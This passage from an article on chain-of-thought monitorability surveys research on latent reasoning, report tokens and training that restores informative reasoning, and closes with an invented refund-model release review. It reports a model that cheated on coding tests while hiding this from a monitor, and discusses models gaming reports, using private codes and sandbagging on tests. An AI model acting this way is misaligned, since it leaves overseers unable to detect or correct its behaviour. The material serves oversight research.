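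Numbers made up a much larger share of the selected tokens than of a full CoT. If a user suggested 27 as the answer to Walt's problem, this method might well keep the 27 but drop the words explaining why the model accepted it. Zhou and colleagues warn that these shortened traces may be less transparent than full ones, and call for safety checks before anyone uses the method in high-stakes settings.

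Zou and colleagues make whole steps latent, selecting them using language models' judgements and the agent's own uncertainty. They keep some key steps in text for tool use and auditing. During reinforcement learning, their 14-billion-parameter agent shifted more of its work into latent steps, although no part of the reward directly favoured this. A developer therefore can't assume that the original division between written and latent steps will stay the same during further training.

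They also tested what a reader could learn from the remaining text. On 560 mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter hybrid wrote an average of 284 tokens, compared with 497 for a text-only agent. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading only the visible text, predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.989 for the hybrid and 0.990 for the text-only agent. The weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.860 for the hybrid and 0.818 for the text-only agent. These results are encouraging for checking mathematics, but a strong monitor can often check the answer by solving the problem itself. The test doesn't show whether the text would reveal a bad motive behind a correct answer.

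Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests a way to make the latent steps readable. They replaced each latent vector with the vector of the closest vocabulary word, rescaled to the original length. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%. When they used latent vectors from other problems instead, accuracy fell to 48.6%. The model therefore depended on the content of its latent steps, but using one word's vector per step preserved nearly all of its accuracy.

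A developer could make this replacement permanent and log the words. The latent steps would then be much like terse text, so it would be worth checking how much of the speedup came from writing less. The words might also have taken on unusual meanings, which an accuracy test can't detect.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on a 26-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text. The model passes vectors as well as words from one revision to the next. Limiting each vector to words with a probability above 3% left benchmark performance about the same, and most of those words were guesses at the final text at or near that position. The model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if these intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't. Engels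 and colleagues warn that the result depends on a design that pulls the vectors towards word vectors, and that other latent models may be much more opaque.

The order of the latent and written steps also matters. In *LaTER* (2026), an ordinary reasoning model first takes several latent steps, then writes a derivation that builds on them. A reader can check the derivation but won't see the options the model rejected during the latent steps. The model may also have settled on its answer before it started writing.

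A better rule for oversight might be for the model to keep routine calculation latent and write down any step that involves a user's opinion, a permission, a choice of tool or a change of plan. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues test whether their written steps reveal misbehaviour, so a developer would have to test this rule from scratch.

### Reserving latent tokens for reports

Ferreira and colleagues suggest setting aside some latent tokens and training them directly for monitorability. They raise this as a question for future research and don't test it. With CODI's six latent tokens, for example, a developer could leave four for solving the problem and train two to report whether a hint had changed the answer:

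L = L(CODI) − λ · log P(Y | reserved tokens)

Y is the correct report, and λ sets how much the report matters during training. A small classifier could read the report in almost no time.

An ordinary probe needs no change to the model, so the reserved tokens would have to do better than one, especially on unfamiliar questions, where some of the probes failed. SIM-CoT's decoder produced uninformative output on common-sense questions, which gives some reason to doubt that direct training would be enough.

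Like probes, the reports would cover only behaviours that someone had thought to label. If the developer later penalised the model for reporting misbehaviour, the model could avoid the penalty by changing its reports without changing its behaviour. A fair test would therefore include wrong hints and unfamiliar tasks, then repeat the measurements after further reinforcement learning.

### Repairing a shortened trace

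Developers can also train a model to write less, but a shorter CoT may leave out things a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to restore them with a second round of training. They reward a CoT for being informative about the output that follows it:

reward = (1/|o|) · [ log P(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ P(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, z the CoT, o the output and |o| its length in tokens. The sum runs over n CoTs that the model wrote for the same prompt, including z. Suppose there are two CoTs and the output is one token long. The model gives that token a probability of 0.8 after z and 0.2 after the other CoT. The average is then 0.5, and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the probability is 0.8 after both, the reward is zero, because z adds nothing specific to this output.

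A model could earn this reward by inventing a code that only it understands. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in the outputs that follow a given CoT, so words have to keep roughly the same effect. They also limit the reward for CoTs that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

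The method was tested on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. Training first compressed its CoT by rewarding correct answers and penalising long responses. A language model then rated each CoT from 0 to 4 on whether it contained the necessary reasoning and whether a person could follow it. On GPQA-Diamond, compression lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The table shows the results of repairing the most compressed version.

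| Test | Lost rating recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy before compression, after it and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

The repair works best on questions like those used in training, and it doesn't undo the loss of accuracy, which is severe on AIME. The ratings also need rechecking, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives the repaired model 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the compressed model's 3.480. The two sets of ratings may therefore not be on the same scale.

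Anwar and colleagues separately tested whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, which a high rating doesn't prove. They started with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a CoT monitor. After the repair, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but it caught 37.4%, up from 1.4%, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. The model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, down from 86.3%, so the training had changed its behaviour as well as its explanations.

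An earlier paper from the group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), shows that a monitor needs the CoT to carry information about the output, but may still fail to extract it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) addresses this by rewarding correct detections by a fixed 122-billion-parameter Qwen monitor. The training therefore depends on that monitor's abilities and on behaviours chosen in advance.

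Anwar and colleagues tested their reward only on written reasoning, and it would not transfer directly to latent tokens. The reward compares different CoTs for the same prompt, but CODI and Coconut normally produce the same latent tokens every time for a given prompt, so the reward's two terms would be equal and it would always be zero. A developer could add randomness to create variation, but the bigger problem is that the reward measures whether the reasoning is informative to the model itself. Written reasoning starts out in a language people can read, and the penalty helps to keep it there. Latent tokens don't start out readable, so the training could fill them with useful information that nobody can read.

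The method fits the written part of a hybrid better. It might also help probes, since Anwar and colleagues found that their training made unsafe responses easier to predict from hidden states in a seven-billion-parameter model that writes its reasoning. It is unknown whether the training would also help probes on latent tokens.

### A worked release review

The review below combines methods from the research discussed so far. It is not an established standard, and the company, results and thresholds are invented.

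A company has an eight-billion-parameter customer-service model that writes out its reasoning, answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The company wants to replace this model with a latent version that can reply within 1.5 seconds. Reviewers compare the latent version with the current model and the other options. They also train a version that answers immediately, so they can calculate how much of the gain from reasoning the latent version keeps.

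To test monitoring, the reviewers create cases that tempt the model to break the refund rules. They give each version the best monitors available for it, including probes in every case and a text reader wherever the reasoning is written out. They set every monitor to flag 1% of honest replies.

| Version | Correct decisions | Time per reply | Bad refunds caught, familiar cases | Bad refunds caught, unfamiliar cases |
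|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 90% | 6.0 s | 85% | 80% |
| Written, with speculative decoding | 90% | 2.1 s | 85% | 80% |
| Smaller model, more text | 86% | 3.5 s | 88% | 84% |
| Hybrid | 89% | 2.8 s | 80% | 70% |
| Latent | 87% | 1.2 s | 83% | 45% |
| Immediate answer | 78% | 0.8 s | 72% | 50% |

The latent version keeps 75% of the reasoning gain and is the only reasoning version that meets the time limit. It looks almost as easy to monitor as the written version on familiar cases, but on unfamiliar cases its monitors miss 55% of bad refunds, compared with 20% for the written version. That is a strong reason not to release it, because customers will bring problems that the test designers didn't foresee.

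The reviewers need enough misbehaviour to trust these percentages. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test sets along with rules for reporting results. For tests that add a hint or temptation, they report a score only if the addition has a positive effect on at least 10% of the problems. Other tests need at least three positive cases. They use 60% of the runs to find problems where the temptation has an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor, so that the same chance result can't both add a problem to the test and inflate the score. When OpenAI applied this method to an earlier experiment, an apparent drop in monitorability turned out to be mostly noise.

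Next, the reviewers swap latent tokens between cases to check whether the decisions depend on them. They also replace each latent vector with its closest word, as Zou and colleagues did. If the model stays accurate and people can follow the words, the company could deploy that version instead and keep a log. If a decoder produces convincing reasons for decisions that had other causes, the reviewers should not count its output as evidence.

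The reviewers then plant a fault that no probe targets, such as approving refunds more readily when customers mention a lawyer. They give one group of investigators the written traces and another group the latent model's decoder and probes, without telling either group what to look for. If seven of ten investigators find the fault in the text and only one of ten finds it with the decoder and probes, the latent version has made this kind of fault harder to discover, and a higher AUROC on known faults can't make up for that.

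A more capable model would also need a safety case, a structured argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes one in which the developer shows that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought (CoT), and that a monitor would detect dangerous reasoning within the CoT. For a latent model, the developer has to test the first claim with the written CoT removed but the latent tokens left on, because the deployed model will have them. If the model can still complete a dangerous task, the developer can't rely on reading its text and needs a different safeguard. Failing the task wouldn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since it may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

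In this example, the company should not let the latent version issue refunds. It could use that version for questions about delivery dates, where the model cannot take actions and a program can check each reply against the order database. Refund requests would go to the written version with speculative decoding, and those customers would wait 2.1 seconds.

Developers should keep written reasoning when a model can take actions that are hard to reverse, when it works for long periods with tools, when outsiders may need to investigate what it did, or while they are still learning how a new model misbehaves. Testing a version that reasons in text and then deploying one that reasons in hidden representations would not be enough, because the two may behave differently. If a task such as emergency braking leaves no time for text, the developer should at least log whatever the model can expose, such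 as a driving model's candidate paths, and keep the weights and decoders needed to examine the model later.
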